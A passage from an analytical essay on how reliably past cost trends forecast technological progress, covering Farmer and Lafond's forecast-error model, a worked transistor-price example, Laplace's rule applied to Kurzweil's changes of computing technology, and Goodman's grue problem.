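Farmer and Lafond tested this by making forecasts from each past date, using only the five most recent yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less often than they would if they were independent. After they corrected for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well.

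Their data for the price of a transistor provide a worked example. It fell at a logarithmic rate of 50 percent a year, with a noise *K* of 0.24, over 38 years of data, or 37 yearly changes. For a ten-year forecast, the variance is

0.24² × (10 + 10²/37) ≈ 0.73.

The correction raises the variance to about 1.32, so the standard deviation is 1.15. Two standard deviations are 2.3, and e^2.3 is about 10, so the true price should be within a factor of ten of the forecast about 95 percent of the time. The next table gives the same calculation for longer periods.

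| Years ahead | Central forecast for the fall in price | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150-fold | 15-fold to 1,500-fold |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 590-fold to 820,000-fold |
| 30 | 3.3 million-fold | 26,000-fold to 410 million-fold |

Even the low end of the 30-year range is an improvement equivalent to a doubling every two years, which is the best support in this section for projecting a trend at all. But the two ends of the range differ by a factor of about 16,000, which is too wide for someone who needs to know the actual price to decide what to build.

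A short record makes the forecast range much wider. Suppose computing per dollar were as noisy as the price of a transistor, and a forecaster had only the three years of data in Epoch AI's series. The central forecast for ten years would be a 54-fold gain, but the range would run from roughly no improvement to about 2,900-fold.

Farmer and Lafond also found that the faster a technology improved, the noisier its progress was, so the fastest trends were the hardest to project precisely. At longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The difference could have been chance for forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but there was some evidence of a real bias beyond that.

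Their results probably make trends look a little too reliable. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. They also needed many years of published prices, which technologies that fail early seldom have.

### Whether the formula covers a change of technology

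Technologies that serve the same purpose can improve at very different rates. Solar and nuclear power both began producing useful electricity in the late 1950s. In 2013 dollars, the price of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013, a factor of 2,330, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose two- or threefold. The price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years and ended roughly where it had started.

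Anyone forecasting the cost of electricity in 1960 would therefore have needed to know which technology would supply it. Kurzweil also projects computing by its purpose rather than by a particular technology. He assumes that the next device will improve as fast as the last, which the history of electricity gives no reason to expect.

Experts did no better than trends at forecasting American nuclear costs. For several decades, their forecasts were too low by a factor of about three.

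Farmer and Lafond left trend breaks in their data, so their measured errors include the breaks that happened, and the formula accounts for some surprises. A switch to a better method can also appear as noise within one series. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than anything else in their table, but it also had the largest noise, at 0.83, and laboratories changed to a quite different sequencing method partway through.

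But most of the series follow a single kind of product. The transistor series contains no year in which manufacturers had to give up silicon, so its noise of 0.24 measures ordinary year-to-year variation. The formula also assumes a constant drift, but a new device could have a different drift for decades.

A projection can fail when the drift changes, as it did for ordinary processors. Coyle and Hampton found that these processors' computing per dollar doubled every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005. Projecting that rate to 2022 would have given about 11 more doublings, but their figures show little more than three. With the noise and record length of the transistor series, the formula puts the chance of such a large shortfall at about one in a thousand. Graphics chips, which doubled every 2.5 years, would have ended just inside the forecast's 95 percent range.

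The slowdown in processors followed the end of Dennard scaling, which was a smaller change than replacing silicon would be. The formula's intervals are therefore reasonable while manufacturers keep improving the same technology, but probably far too narrow when they have to replace it.

### Counting past successes

Kurzweil's case for the next technology relies on the fact that the earlier ones arrived. A rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a record into a probability. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is

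(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, all values of that chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If all *s* trials so far have succeeded, the chance that the next *k* also succeed is (s + 1) / (s + k + 1). Kurzweil's forecast for the whole century probably requires several changes of technology, so *k* should be greater than 1.

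The number of times exponential growth has carried over from one computing technology to the next depends on what counts as a success. Kurzweil's five technologies give four successes, one for each change. But by Nordhaus's figures there was hardly any growth before the mid-1940s, so only the changes to transistors and to integrated circuits had fast growth both before and after. If a success requires the old device to have stalled before the new one took over, there is at most one, and it is doubtful: the integrated circuit, which arrived when hand wiring had become an obstacle.

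| Changes that count | Successes | Chance for the next change | Chance for the next three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Kurzweil's | 4 | 83% | 63% |
| Fast growth before and after | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Old technology had stalled | 1 | 67% | 40% |
| Old technology had stalled, strict count | 0 | 50% | 25% |

Much of each percentage comes from Laplace's assumptions. The last row uses no evidence, yet it gives an even chance. Adding the whole history of computing, four successes, raises the estimate by only 33 percentage points, to 83 percent.

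The assumptions also fit computing badly. The chance of success surely varies from one change of technology to the next, since silicon's successor will have to compete with a far more mature technology than the relays that vacuum tubes replaced. Later changes depended on earlier ones, since integrated circuits are made of transistors.

The four changes are also not a random sample, because they leave out the technologies that were meant to be successors but failed. If growth had stopped with the vacuum tube, nobody would now cite computing as an example of unstoppable progress.

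The answer also depends on the unit counted. Computing has grown for about 80 years, since 1945. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 52 percent chance that growth continues in every one of the next 75 years, to 2100. The rule provides no basis for choosing between years and devices.

Laplace applied his rule to the rising of the sun, and added that someone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident than the rule suggests. In computing, too, an engineer's knowledge of heat, materials and manufacturing costs is much better evidence than a count of four, but it can lower the estimate as well as raise it.

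### Choosing what to project

Forecasters can also choose a measure after they have seen how it behaved. Kurzweil had good reasons to prefer speed per unit cost to the size or number of transistors. But a forecaster with several reasonable measures can usually find one that has grown smoothly.

Suppose that there are ten such measures, and that each has a one in five chance of looking exponential for a century by luck alone. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

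1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89 percent.

Real measures of computing are closely related, so luck alone could not explain Kurzweil's chart this easily. The calculation mainly shows why a good fit to old data deserves less trust than a forecast. In 2000, clock speed would also have looked like an excellent measure of progress, but its exponential growth ended about four years later. Kurzweil fixed both the measure and the formula for his 2001 curve in advance, so its failure by 2025 is stronger evidence than the close fit of any later chart.

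Even fixing a measure in advance leaves a deeper problem, which is that past cases alone can't settle which description of them to project. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in the 1950s with the invented word "grue", for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date was both green and grue. The evidence for the two descriptions is the same, but they lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds examined later.

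Goodman answered that people should project the terms they have used successfully in earlier predictions. This favors "green," which has a long record of such use, over "grue," which has none. His rule is harder to apply to technology, where several descriptions have similar records.

Kurzweil's account of computing and Moravec's, which is based on miniaturisation, both fit the historical record. Their predictions differ only once components reach the size of atoms, and Kurzweil's projection beyond that point depends on his account being right. Choosing between them therefore requires evidence about causes rather than more data from the twentieth century. The slowdown after Dennard scaling ended is such evidence, and it favours miniaturisation.

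Kurzweil partly answers the question of which trends to project by limiting his law to information technologies, because, he argues, storing or processing a bit takes hardly any material. Critics had asked him whether razors, which went from one blade to two and then four, would soon have eight, and he replied that shavers are "not (yet)" an information technology.

The data support this distinction to some extent. In Farmer and Lafond's table, the costs of transistors, memory chips, hard disks and DNA sequencing fell at logarithmic rates of 45 to 84 percent a year, while no chemical's rate exceeded 12 percent. But the word "yet" makes the category flexible. If a technology counts as information technology only once it starts improving quickly, the law can't be wrong. Handling information also doesn't guarantee a device any particular rate of improvement, since improvement in processors slowed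 after 2005.

Kurzweil has also changed his mind about how far the trend extends. In 2001 he did not expect computing to approach the limits of matter and energy this century. By 2010 he had calculated that it would reach them late in the century, although the data on past machines had hardly changed.

### Warnings that came too early

Defenders of the trend can point out that sceptics have a poor record too. The warnings about chips in the mid-1970s and in 1996 came too early, and Modis's ceiling for transistor counts was too low. Kurzweil also cites the human genome project, which critics calculated would take thousands of years at the speed of the first machines. Scientists finished the 15-year project slightly early.

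These failed forecasts are a good reason to discount confident announcements that progress is about to end. Critics of the genome project wrongly assumed that machines would not get faster. In all these cases, someone who trusted the trend over the experts would have predicted better.

The sceptics were sometimes right, though. Clock speeds stopped rising, and the price-performance of ordinary processors began to improve more slowly. People remember the false alarms about Moore's law as a whole better than the correct warnings about its parts. The false alarms are also a small set of past cases chosen with hindsight, so they have the same weaknesses as Kurzweil's four changes of technology.

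Kurzweil was among those who predicted the end of Moore's law too early, saying it would come by 2019. His prediction, like the others about chips, failed because silicon lasted longer than expected, so these failed predictions are not evidence of how quickly silicon's successor will improve.
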